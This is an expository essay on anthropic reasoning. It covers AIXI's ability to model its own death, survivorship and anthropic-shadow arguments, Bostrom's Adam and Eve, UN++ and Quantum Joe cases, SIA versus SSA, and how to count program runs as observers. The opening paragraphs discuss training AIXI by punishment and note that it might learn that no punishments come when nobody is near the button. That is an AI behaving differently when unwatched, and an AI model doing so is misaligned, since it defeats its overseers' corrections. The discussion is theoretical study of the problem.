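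AIXI can represent its own death, though critics sometimes say otherwise, because Solomonoff's mixture already includes programs that stop producing output forever. Specialists in AIXI add that the end of all input is in practice the same as a permanently blank input with a fixed reward, which could be the worst possible one. AIXI already gives that pattern some weight. They admit that it may drop the anvil on itself before it learns that this is a bad idea, but so may any learner, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. They suggest teaching it as adults teach children, with very low rewards when it approaches danger.

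Bensinger doubts that such training would be reliable. AIXI would learn to predict its programmers' punishments, and it might notice that none come when nobody is near the button. Small punishments near a cliff edge can't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a robot that rescues climbers can't avoid cliffs altogether.

The specialists are right that a first mistake can be fatal for any learner. But people avoid falling anvils without having died first, because they have seen what happens to others and believe they are similar. AIXI can learn that crushed robots stop moving. Bensinger objects that it can't apply this to itself in the same way, because its hypothesis class contains no world with an AIXI agent in it. AIXI might instead generalize from partial damage. If covering its lens has turned its pictures black and unplugging its motor has made its actions useless, it could predict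 that being crushed will do both. Bensinger answers that it could also conclude that its body was only getting in its way. Neither side shows which conclusion comes from the shorter program.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the specialists' reply a mathematical form. Solomonoff's forecast is a *semimeasure*, meaning that it can leave some probability unassigned, and Martin and colleagues interpret the unassigned part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If ν is the forecast, h the history, a the next action and e a possible percept, this chance is

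L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

For example, if an agent assigns its two possible percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it assigns death the remaining 0.1. An agent that receives no percept has no history from which to choose its next action, so it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues then replace the missing probability with a "death state", in which the agent receives the same percept forever with a reward of 0. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward in the new environment as in the old one. This confirms that a blank input can be equivalent to death, but it also shows that the input's reward has to be exactly 0, which isn't always the worst reward available.

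Suppose an agent knows that its environment has ten steps left and that it can earn a reward of 0.3 on each. Carrying on is worth 3 and dropping the anvil on itself is worth 0, so it carries on. Now subtract 1 from every reward. Carrying on is worth −7, but dropping the anvil is still worth 0 because the agent receives no rewards after death, so it drops the anvil. In an environment without death, the subtraction would not change the agent's choices, since all its options would lose the same amount. A designer can restore this invariance by adding an explicit death state and reducing its reward from 0 to −1 per step as well, which makes dropping the anvil worth −10.

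Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows the true environment. The agent avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value, but seeks death whenever it can if rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent competent enough to destroy itself would do so, but they accept that a suicidal agent could be dangerous.

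AIXI has to learn its environment, but it can't learn the risk of death in the usual way. Let μ be a risky environment, and let μ_norm be the safe version obtained by normalizing μ at each step. Each time the agent survives a step with a 10% risk of death, the odds of μ against μ_norm fall by 10%. After 44 such steps, they are about a hundredth of their starting value. Only the agent's death could raise the odds, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

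Martin and colleagues prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to 0 along the sequence of actions it takes, whatever the true risk. If the risk stays at 10% per step, almost no agent survives long enough to approach this limit. But the proof also covers typical histories of the safe version, so it describes what an agent that keeps surviving will come to believe.

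The theorem doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. Suppose one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff. An agent that initially believes the jump is fatal never jumps, so its data never favour the hypothesis that the jump is safe over the hypothesis that it is fatal. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever but "not necessarily that it is immortal". It becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

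### Surviving ten uses of a device

Suppose a device is equally likely to be safe or lethal. A safe device never kills its user, while a lethal one has a one-half chance of doing so at each use. A man has used the device ten times and survived. Is it a mistake for him to grow more confident that it is safe?

Ordinary conditioning compares the probability of his survival under each hypothesis. He was certain to survive if the device is safe, and had a chance of (1/2)^10, or 1/1024, if it is lethal. The odds are therefore 1024 to 1 that the device is safe, and his chance of dying at the next use is about 0.05%.

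Another argument leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Anyone able to check whether he has survived will find that he has. The observation therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses and is no evidence for either. His chance of dying at the next use is still 25%, and by the same reasoning it would be 25% after a thousand uses.

The second argument takes his survival as given, but still uses the odds from before the first use. Suppose 1,024 people get safe devices and another 1,024 get lethal ones. After ten uses, about 1,025 people are alive, of whom 1,024 have safe devices. Among people able to look, the odds of having a safe device are already 1024 to 1, and looking doesn't change them. If all the survivors are confident that their devices are safe, about one of them will be wrong. That person is in the position of AIXI in a risky environment.

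One way of choosing survivors does leave the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose a researcher has one device and keeps recruiting new users until someone survives ten uses, then interviews only that person. A lethal device would also produce a survivor eventually, after about a thousand deaths on average. A journalist who knows the procedure and hears only that the researcher found a survivor therefore learns nothing about whether the device is lethal.

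SIA, which favours worlds with more observers in the reasoner's situation, agrees with ordinary conditioning. SSA, which treats the reasoner as a random member of a reference class, may not. Suppose a factory makes a million devices, which are equally likely to be all safe or all lethal, and each device has one user. All million users survive ten uses if the devices are safe, compared with about 977 if they are lethal.

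| Rule | Reference class | Odds that the devices are safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | None needed | 1024 to 1 |
| SSA | Everyone who used a device | 1024 to 1 |
| SSA | Only those who survived ten uses | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, every member of the reference class has survived ten uses on either hypothesis, so finding oneself among them is not evidence for either. This holds because someone will almost certainly survive even if the devices are lethal. If there is only one device, a lethal one usually leaves no survivor. A reasoner who rules out the worlds without a survivor then gets 1024 to 1 against the device being lethal, even with the narrow reference class.

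### The anthropic shadow

Humanity is in a similar position when it estimates its own risk of extinction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that our survival can't show that doomsday catastrophes are rare, because observers can only find that their own species has survived. If intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, they argued, the Earth's age is consistent even with a typical region of space being sterilized every thousand years.

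Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended this to events that are not always fatal. The name refers to the catastrophes we could not find in our past because we would not exist if they had happened. Let P be the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Given that we exist, the probability that there was an eruption is

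PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. The true chance is then 5.5 times the figure our survival suggests, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we underestimate such risks. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches 0, so they infer that historical records should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

This affects a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Some people feared that high-energy collisions might turn empty space into a lower-energy state, and that the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions than accelerators do for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

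Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 5.5 but not the conclusion. If we knew that P was 1/2, we should expect survivors to find eruptions in about one period out of eleven. But survivors who find this needn't estimate P at 1/2, because they also have to consider how unlikely their survival would have been if P were that high.

To see the difference, suppose a record of eleven periods contains one eruption, which was not fatal, and Q is again 0.1. The table gives the probability of this evidence if P is 1/2 and if P is 1/11.

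| Evidence | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.391 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 0.386 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 0.039 |

Survival favours the lower chance by about 281 to 1. Once we take survival as given, the single eruption favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1. Together they favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. With ten eruptions in 110 periods, the combined odds would exceed 10^18 to 1. Thomas concludes that if the record is long enough, the observed frequency is a good estimate of P, just as it is for a coin. He thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider only the evidence from eruptions with survival taken as given, though he finds their exact position unclear. He calls this a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how probable a hypothesis was before the latest evidence.

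*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum essay, also concludes that the naive estimate is probably all right, but acknowledges a high chance that it missed something, because many capable people accept anthropic shadow.

Thomas also answers the comparison with Eddington's coarse fishing net, where the mesh has nothing to do with what lives in the pond. If somebody had instead designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, its large holes would be good evidence that there are no small fish, even though it still couldn't have caught any. Conclusions should depend on the evidence someone has, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

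His main argument compares Jack, who lives on the Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so she can clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack couldn't have made that discovery, but he and Jill may know all the same facts about both planets, including that they both exist. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". These two possibilities seem equally likely whatever the value of P, so learning which one is true shouldn't change anyone's estimate of P, and Jack should treat the Earth's survival as the same evidence Jill does.

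This argument applies less directly to the destruction of empty space, which would kill the Martians too. An observer like Jill would have to be outside the destroyed region, and news of the destruction could not reach her before the destruction itself did. Defending Hut and Rees therefore requires the general principle that only the evidence we have matters.

### What the corrections leave out

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural extinction rate of our species from the roughly 200,000 years it has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They then tested how selection might weaken this result. If a species needs 200,000 years before any of its members can study their own history, every member who does so will find a past at least that long. In this extreme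 case, their corrected calculation supports both risks equally.

Thomas objects that the correction takes it as given that humans became able to study their past. He argues that this is evidence of a low extinction risk, because a species facing a high risk would probably have died out first. When he includes this evidence in the calculation, he gets the original odds of a million to one. The time humans need to develop doesn't affect the odds, as long as it doesn't depend on the extinction rate.

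He makes the same objection to the method that Tegmark and Bostrom used to avoid the selection effect. They reasoned that if cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that such catastrophes happen on average less than once every 2.5 billion years. Counting the 13.7 billion years without a catastrophe gives a stronger limit of about once every 4.5 billion years. Both methods suggest that the risk is low, but Tegmark and Bostrom's method discards some of the evidence that it is.

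### The part of the dispute that remains

Thomas's case depends on how a reasoner should treat facts about who he is. Suppose Jack starts out knowing what kinds of people exist but not which of them he is. Learning "I am Jack" then favours worlds with fewer people, as in the Doomsday argument, and so a higher risk of fatal eruptions. The same would happen to Jill, and even to someone tossing an ordinary coin if the result affected how many people would live. SIA can cancel this effect, but Thomas prefers to avoid the question. He requires people in normal situations to match their beliefs to the chances they know, whatever they would have believed before knowing who they were. He expects this requirement to be controversial.

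A comment in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum discussion of his paper, gives a small case for comparing the rules. The annual risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability. One person lives in each year until extinction, and the world lasts at most three years. Someone who lives in the third year knows that the world survived two chances of extinction. The probability of surviving both is 0.25 if the annual risk is 1/2 and 0.81 if it is 1/10.

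SIA therefore gives odds of 3.24 to 1 for the lower risk. SSA gives the same odds if the reference class is everyone who ever lives, because every world with a third person contains exactly three people. But for the person who lives in the first year, SIA leaves the odds even, while SSA gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 for the higher risk, because a first person is more typical of a world that ends early. SSA can therefore make the future look more dangerous, but each year of survival is still evidence of safety.

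One way to defend the anthropic shadow is to assume that the universe contains so many inhabited planets that some survive at any level of risk, and to count only observers with a history as long as ours. Survival is then no evidence of low risk, as with the million devices when the reference class contains only survivors. Some defenders reach the same result by imagining a player who leaves the game on losing. They think "I am still playing" can't be informative because it is all such a player can ever observe. But a player who reasons like this would never come to trust a safe device, however often it had worked.

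The disagreement matters less when the evidence doesn't come from Earth's survival. Ćirković and colleagues accept that we can use what astronomers know about our part of the galaxy to estimate the risk of a star or black hole passing close to the solar system. They also point out that telescope searches for asteroids now provide better estimates of the impact risk than old craters on Earth do.

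## Adam and Eve: choices about how many observers will exist

People's plans, like catastrophes, can determine how many people will ever live. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) describes people who make the size of the future population depend on some event. If they apply SSA and include everyone who will ever live in their reference class, they should change their estimate of that event's probability, even when they cannot affect the event.

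### The serpent's advice

Eve and Adam are the first two humans. They know that if they embrace, Eve might bear a child. They would then have to leave Eden, and their billions of descendants would cover the Earth with misery. A serpent tells them not to worry. It argues that if Eve has a child, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, whereas if she doesn't, they were certain to be the first two. The serpent concludes by Bayes' theorem that the risk of a child is less than one in a billion.

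To check this, suppose the chance of pregnancy is one half, and that only two people will ever live if Eve has no child, but ten billion will if she has one.

| | No child | Child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| People who ever live | 2 | 10^10 |
| Chance of being among the first two | 1 | 2/10^10 |
| Weight under SSA | 1/2 | 1/10^10 |
| Weight under SIA | 1 | 1 |

SSA weights each outcome by its prior multiplied by the chance of being among the first two people. Dividing the weight for a child by the sum of both weights gives a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. SIA also multiplies each weight by the number of people, which exactly cancels the small chance of being among the first two, so the probability of a child stays at one half.

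Bostrom argues that under SSA, Eve should think her risk of pregnancy negligible even if she has a huge pool of pregnancy statistics collected from beings outside her reference class.

The same arithmetic is reasonable in a lottery. Suppose a printer produces two numbered tickets if a coin lands tails and ten billion if it lands heads. A clerk then draws one ticket at random and gets number 2. She can be almost sure that the coin landed tails, because she was far more likely to draw that number from a batch of two than from a batch of ten billion. *Antropocentric Bias* makes a similar point with green balls from a larger and a smaller group, and concludes that such reasoning doesn't require observers.

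But no one picked Eve at random from a group of people, and her place in history is fixed before anything determines how many people will follow. Under SSA, she should still reason as if she were a random draw, though Bostrom notes that SSA doesn't assume a time-travelling stork could have dropped her anywhere in history.

### The wounded deer and the shuffled deck

In the second case, Adam and Eve have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of getting up every morning to hunt, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam then rests and waits for the deer.

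Bostrom gives the deer a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. If no deer comes, there will be ten billion people. The SSA weights are then 1/10,000 for a deer and about 2/10^10 for no deer, so Adam should think the deer has only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of failing to appear. On mornings when he doesn't form the intention, he should expect no deer, so he may start to believe that he has magical powers.

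Adam must threaten to have far more offspring if he wants a deer to appear on more than one morning. The prior probability of a deer on two particular mornings is 1 in 100 million. Bostrom estimates that Adam would have to intend at least on the order of ten million offspring, but that would give him only about a 5% chance of two deer. Even odds would require about 200 million offspring for two mornings and about 2 × 10^40 for ten.

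In the third case, Adam shuffles a deck of cards in the morning. Later Eve, who has had no contact with the cards, chooses the queen of spades to be the top card, and they resolve to have a child unless it is. Under SSA, the chance that they will find a different card on top is about 1 in 100 million, so Eve seems to have affected the past.

John Leslie, who defends the Doomsday argument, doesn't accept the serpent's conclusion. He thinks SSA works smoothly only when the relevant part of the future is already as good as determined, and whether Eve gets pregnant may not be. Bostrom answers that we can ask what SSA would imply in a deterministic world. Leslie's objection also doesn't seem to apply to the card case, since the top card is already in place when Eve makes her plan.

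### UN++

People might someday be able to carry out Bostrom's next case. In 2100, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government called UN++ learns that a series of n gamma-ray bursts (flashes of high-energy radiation from space) may occur near human settlements. The bursts would damage the settlements but not destroy all of them. Astronomers give each burst a 90% chance of happening. UN++ lists the possible bursts and resolves that, for each one that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by m.

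Under SSA, a burst has a weight of 0.9/m and its absence a weight of 0.1, so the probability of each burst falls from 90% to 9/(m + 9). If m is 1,000, that is about 0.9%. With ten bursts on the list, UN++ can be about 91% confident that none will happen, although the chance of this is 1 in ten billion by the astronomers' figures. But if all ten happened, UN++ would have to multiply the human population by 10^30.

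### Why Bostrom sees no hidden influence

The planners' probabilities change as if a signal passed from the plan to Eve's body, the deer or the bursts, although none does. Bostrom argues that even if SSA is correct, we shouldn't infer any strange causation.

The calculation gives Adam reason to expect a deer, but it doesn't show that a deer will come. A bystander outside Adam's reference class who knew all the same objective facts couldn't think "I am one of the first two humans", and so would give the deer a probability of 1 in 10,000 whether or not Adam forms his intention.

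Bostrom then asks what would have happened if Adam, who in fact made no plan, had made it. He uses a simplified version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. We consider a possible world where Adam makes the plan but the laws are the same and so, as far as possible, is the history up to that morning. The deer are where they actually were, and no law connects them with Adam's plan, so almost certainly none limps past the cave. For Adam, the plan is evidence that a deer will appear, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause one to appear.

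Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use its conclusion, because he doesn't know, as we do, that many people were born after him. If he knew that we would exist, he would be certain that his plan would fail, because we exist only if he has a child, and under the plan he has one only if no deer comes.

So SSA misleads Adam. Bostrom doesn't count this against it, since probabilistic reasoning always misleads some people in unusual circumstances. In his example of a prison with ninety blue cells and ten red ones, the ten prisoners who bet on blue and lose are merely unlucky. He admits that the comparison is harder to apply to Adam, because the number of people depends on the outcome.

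Running the deer experiment on many planets and counting how often Adam is right could not show that SSA is wrong about an Adam who is alone in the universe, because SSA gives a different answer when other planets have people on them. Suppose one other planet has ten billion people, all in Adam's reference class. If his plan failed, the total number of people would then only double, so under SSA the probability of a deer is about 2 in 10,000 instead of nearly 1. With many such planets, the probability under SSA is almost the same as the bystander's.

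Adam also has to be extremely sure of his story. Milan Ćirković suggested that realistic doubts might make these cases somewhat less troubling. Suppose Adam thinks there is a 1% chance that, after a child, only four people will ever live. Being among the first two of four isn't surprising, so his probability for a deer falls to about 2%. Bostrom replies that doubts reduce the strange result without removing it, and 2% is still about 200 times the bystander's figure.

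UN++ raises a further objection, because we might really be able to create such a government. If we can set up the plan, and a long series of bursts would then fail to happen, we may seem to have power over the bursts already. Bostrom rejects this inference. The probability that the bursts will not happen given that we adopt the plan can be high, even if it is false that they would not have happened had we adopted it. He adds that anyone who accepts SSA should consider it astronomically unlikely that UN++ will ever carry out such a plan, because that would require either the long series of coincidences or our being among the very first of an enormous number of people.

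Whether UN++ should adopt the plan depends on its theory of choice. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act by what it is evidence for, would recommend the plan if the bursts are bad enough. A causal decision theorist normally would not. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom also considers someone who would count a long enough series of coincidences as causation. On this view, if UN++ expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to believe that the plan works and should adopt it. If it expects not to, it has reason to believe that the plan does not work. Either expectation leads to the decision that confirms it, just as several different forecasts of a bank run can each turn out to be accurate.

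Bostrom's last case involves a known physical chance. Quantum Joe, alone in the cosmos, builds a device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a one in ten chance. Any digit except 0 triggers a machine that makes ten thousand clones of him. Under SSA he should be about 99.9% sure of a 0. This appears to violate Lewis's *Principal Principle*, that people should match their beliefs to the physical chances they know. Bostrom answers that the principle doesn't apply to people with certain kinds of extra information, such as Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers. The correct physical chance of a 0 is still 10%, but Joe shouldn't use it as his degree of belief.

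### Changing the reference class

Bostrom argues that SSA does not imply magical powers, but he still finds its advice to Eve, Adam and Joe "deeply counterintuitive". He addresses this in the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, by dividing each observer's life into short *observer-moments* and letting different moments have different reference classes.

He explains this with a coin toss. On heads, a machine creates a person with a black beard and a person with a white beard. On tails, it creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where they can see their beards. Each hour of each person's life counts as one observer-moment, so heads produces four and tails produces two. In each case, exactly one of these moments belongs to someone who can see that his beard is black.

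If all moments are in one reference class, the moment when the man sees his black beard has a probability of 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so he should then give heads a probability of 1/3. If he instead puts moments like that one in a class of their own, its probability is 1 either way, and heads stays at 1/2. Similarly, Adam can exclude the later people who already know whether the deer came. His reference class then contains the same two people waiting outside the cave under both hypotheses, so he gives the deer a probability of 1 in 10,000.

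This remedy requires an exception to ordinary conditioning. In the dark, the man gives heads a probability of 1/2, but a probability of 1/3 given that his beard is black. When he sees that it is black, ordinary conditioning would lower his probability for heads to 1/3. Bostrom replies that the man has also lost the information that he is now in the dark, so he need not simply add his beard's color to what he believed before.

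A bookmaker could still exploit the change. In the dark, everyone would pay 2/3 of a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, with a refund for anyone whose beard turns out to be white. Once the lights came on, the black-bearded man would sell his ticket for half a dollar, losing a sixth of a dollar however the coin landed. No other bettor gains anything to offset the loss.

The reference class can't be as narrow as possible either. Suppose it included only moments that feel exactly like one's own, and consider two theories of an enormous universe. On one theory, most observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, as we do. On the other, most measure 3.1 degrees, but a few deluded observers measure 2.7. Both theories imply that somebody makes our measurement, and everyone in the narrowest class makes it. The measurement would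 then favour neither theory, so cosmologists couldn't learn from it.

In the final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom points out that a class only slightly wider than the narrowest one solves this problem, while the arguments about Adam, UN++ and Joe need a very wide class. He therefore treats an argument as scientifically solid if it works with any reasonable class. But he expects the choice of class to remain partly subjective, like the choice of prior probabilities. He accepts that someone could keep the universal class and follow the serpent's advice.

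### SIA and the presumptuous philosopher

SIA avoids these results without making an exception to ordinary conditioning. In the beard case, there are two people in the dark if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, so SIA gives heads a prior probability of 2/3. Conditioning on seeing a black beard then lowers it to 1/2. Anyone who updates by conditioning can end at 1/2 only by starting at 2/3.

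Ken Olum defended SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, a preprint from 2000, by arguing that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) goes further, claiming that every rival view must accept the Doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Bostrom's changing reference class is meant to avoid both. Whether it succeeds depends largely on whether a reasoner may depart from ordinary conditioning the way the man with the black beard does.

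The main drawback of SIA is that it justifies Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher*, who tells physicists to skip an experiment because one of their two theories implies a trillion times as many observers. Suppose the physicists do the experiment anyway, and it supports the theory with fewer observers. If such experiments give the wrong answer once in a million times, the odds are still a million to one for the theory with more observers, so the philosopher should conclude that the experiment went wrong.

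Bostrom compares this with a fair coin that decides how many people a machine creates, one on tails or a hundred on heads. Under SIA, someone who hasn't yet seen his cell number is 99% sure of heads, while under SSA, someone who has found himself in cell 1 is 99% sure of tails. Bostrom sees no relevant difference between the SIA user's reasoning and the philosopher's, so he concludes that anyone who rejects the philosopher's argument can't use SIA for the coin.

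### Whether Adam needs a number at all

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) questions an assumption that SSA and SIA share. She argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign probabilities purely about one's own location among observers. She holds that in practice such probabilities express a person's goals. The 90% in the prison might then reflect a wish for as many prisoners as possible to win their bets.

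Adlam also draws on *Bertrand's paradox*, in which spreading belief evenly over the possibilities gives different answers depending on how one describes them. For instance, in one of Bostrom's examples, a man with no lasting memory spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. Spreading belief evenly over the rooms gives him a probability of 1/2 of being in the first, while spreading it evenly over the hours gives 2/3. Bostrom prefers the hours, but Adlam denies that every rational person must follow such principles.

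The serpent's calculation depends on such a probability, the 2 in ten billion chance of being among the first two people if there is a child. If Adlam is right, Eve doesn't have to accept that figure and can keep the medical chance of one half. But then people in the prison case don't have to accept the answer that many find obvious either.

### What a bystander would measure

A randomized experiment would distinguish Adam's plan from a physical influence. If a coin toss decides each hour whether a processor works hard or idles, as in the earlier thermometer example, a technician in the room will find that the thermometer reads about five degrees higher in busy hours. The program on the processor can find the same difference, and neither needs to know how many observers exist.

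Suppose a coin toss decides whether Adam forms his intention one morning. The bystander outside his reference class gives the deer a 1 in 10,000 chance whichever way the coin lands, and so finds that the plan has no effect. If Adam uses SSA with the universal reference class and forms the intention, he is almost certain that a deer will appear. The bystander can explain Adam's near-certainty without adding anything to the laws that govern deer, because it comes entirely from how Adam counts himself among the people who may ever live.

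## One program running on different machines

A program can have its exact source code but no information about which machine is running it. It might be running on one processor or a thousand, and the processors may use different amounts of energy per run. If energy is limited, the amount each run uses also determines how many runs there are. Energy use then affects the evidence both causally, by warming any thermometer near the processor, and through selection, by changing how many runs exist to read that thermometer.

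### A budget of a thousand joules

This example uses invented figures. Two equally likely worlds each have 1,000 joules for running a certain program. A run uses 1 joule in the efficient world and 10 joules in the wasteful one, both far above Landauer's bound. The efficient world therefore has 1,000 runs and the wasteful world has 100. All the runs start in the same state, and the program knows everything about the set-up except which world it is in.

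Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1,000 = 500 for the efficient world and 1/2 × 100 = 50 for the wasteful one, so the efficient world has a probability of 10/11. Under SSA, with runs of the program as the reference class, the probability stays at 1/2, because in either world every member of that class is a run of the program. If the class also includes 99,000 other observers who exist in either case, SSA gives about 0.908, almost the same as SIA. SIA and SSA with the narrower class disagree because the budget is fixed. If both worlds instead ran the program 100 times, both rules would give 1/2.

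Suppose a thermometer beside the processor shows 22 °C plus 0.05 °C for each watt the processor draws, as in the earlier example. Each run takes a tenth of a second, and the thermometer responds at once. The processor draws 10 W in the efficient world and 100 W in the wasteful one, so the thermometer shows 22.5 °C or 27 °C. Before looking, a program that uses SIA expects a reading of 22.9 °C on average, and one that uses SSA expects 24.75 °C.

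A single temperature reading practically ends the disagreement. If the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the two expected readings are nine standard deviations apart, and a reading at either value changes the odds by a factor of about 4 × 10^17. SIA's factor of ten hardly matters after that. But the program may have to act before it takes a reading, for example by deciding whether to switch on a fan.

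We could try to find the better rule by scoring forecasts. Suppose a fair coin picks the world, we repeat the set-up many times, and we score each run's forecast by its log loss in bits.

| Rule | Loss per run, efficient world | Loss per run, wasteful world | Average over coin tosses | Average over runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | 0.14 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| SSA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

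SSA scores better if each coin toss counts once, and SIA scores better if each run does. The score can't settle the dispute between them, because whoever designs it must first decide whether to count the extra runs.

### Buses, wolves and runs

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, calls the difficulty behind such puzzles the *indeterminate selection problem*. The problem is how to spread belief over the possible outcomes when nobody has specified the procedure that picks one, and it arises for marbles as well as minds. If two theories predicted different numbers of marbles in the universe, scientists who saw a marble on the table would still run the experiment, even though the argument for skipping it uses the same arithmetic as the presumptuous philosopher's.

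Statisticians know SIA's arithmetic as *length-biased sampling*. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes long, equally often. The average gap is 12 minutes, which suggests an average wait of 6. But someone who arrives at a random time is twice as likely to arrive in a long gap, so the average wait is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 4, or about 6.7 minutes. In general, if a proportion p_k of groups have size k, the probability of landing in a group of size k is

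w(k) p_k / Σ w(k) p_k

where the sum runs over all sizes and w(k) is the weight for size k. For the buses, w(k) = k. Burock points out that SIA uses the same weight, while SSA roughly divides the number of members in your situation by k. In the energy illustration, the weights are therefore 1,000 and 100 under SIA, and 1 and 1 under SSA.

He warns that the formula for buses doesn't always apply. Suppose a forest contains either a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, with equal probability, and a guide shows you a wolf, as he would have done in either case. The probability that the forest contains the larger pack stays at 1/2. If instead both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, the probability that it belongs to the larger pack is 2/3. The energy illustration seems closer to the case with one pack, since only one of its two worlds exists, which favours 1/2.

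However, the guide matters more than the number of packs. Suppose there is one pack and no guide, and each wolf has a 1% chance of crossing your path today. Your chance of seeing a wolf is about 4.9% if the pack has five wolves and 9.6% if it has ten, so a sighting favours the larger pack by nearly two to one. The corresponding question for the program is whether it was bound to find itself running. SSA treats this as certain in either world, while SIA treats each possible run as a separate chance. You couldn't tell which treatment is right from a complete physical description of the two worlds.

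Burock mainly objects that counting observers amounts to an unstated dualism. Defenders of SSA and SIA should say so if observers differ in some basic way from other physical patterns. Otherwise, there is no reason to count observers instead of something else. In the energy illustration, one could count joules instead of runs, and the worlds would then have equal weight. A user of SIA can reply that a run is wondering which world it is in and a joule isn't. But this reply assumes that the wondering is special, which is what Burock wants SIA's defenders to justify.

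### What counts as one run

Even people who agree to count runs may disagree about how many there are. Suppose the wasteful processor uses ten joules because it consists of ten identical circuits that carry out the same steps at the same time. If each circuit counts as a run, the wasteful world also has 1,000 runs, and SIA gives the efficient world 1/2 instead of 10/11.

Bostrom raised a similar problem about a computer that engineers gradually split into two. If the computer runs a mind, it is hard to say when one mind becomes two. One proposal avoids choosing a moment by making a computer's weight proportional to the thickness of its wires. A computer with wires two atoms thick then has as much weight as two computers with wires one atom thick, so splitting it doesn't change the total weight. But a simulated person who accepted this proposal should pay to be transferred to thicker wires,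 even though she would notice no difference.

Maroney and Timpson's object, at the other extreme, "computes" only because someone relabels its states. If relabelling were enough, every world would contain as many runs of a program as anyone chose to define, and a rule that counts runs would give no answer. The rules for counting observers therefore depend on a theory of what it takes to run a program.

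### Weighting observers by the length of their description

The proposal about wires comes from attempts to apply Solomonoff induction to observers. Wei Dai suggested this approach on a mailing list in the late 1990s but has since given it up. Its supporters assume that the shortest programs that print an observer's data have two separate parts, one that computes a world and one that finds the observer in it and prints what the observer sees. If finding one copy of an observer takes k more bits than finding another copy in the same world, the first copy gets 2^(−k) times the weight of the second.

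Suppose a Solomonoff predictor receives pictures from a camera. An engineer duplicates both the camera and the predictor, then puts one pair in a red room and the other in a green room. Programs that track the camera in the red room fit the past data as well as programs that track the one in the green room. If the two kinds of program are equally long, the predictor assigns probability 1/2 to seeing red. If a huge arrow points at the camera in the red room, so that a program needs three more bits to locate the camera in the green room, the probability of red is 8/9. The predictor assigns little probability to a mixture of the two pictures, because a program that tracks both cameras has to be longer. A person about to enter a duplicating machine might object that she has nothing to be uncertain about, since both copies will exist and both will be her.

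Landmarks can also mislead the predictor. If one of a trillion identical computers stands next to a tiny black hole, the shortest way to find that computer may be to look beside the black hole. If somebody then moves the black hole to another computer, the predictor will expect its data to come from that computer.

For the energy illustration, the answer depends on how the shortest programs pick out a run. Suppose the two worlds take the same number of bits to describe. The table gives the total weight of the runs in each world for three ways of picking out a run.

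| How a program picks out a run | Efficient world | Wasteful world | Probability of the efficient world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 30-bit address in either world | 1,000 × 2^(−30) | 100 × 2^(−30) | 0.91 |
| A number just long enough for that world's runs (10 or 7 bits) | 1,000 × 2^(−10) | 100 × 2^(−7) | 0.56 |
| A number n with a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)) | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.50 |

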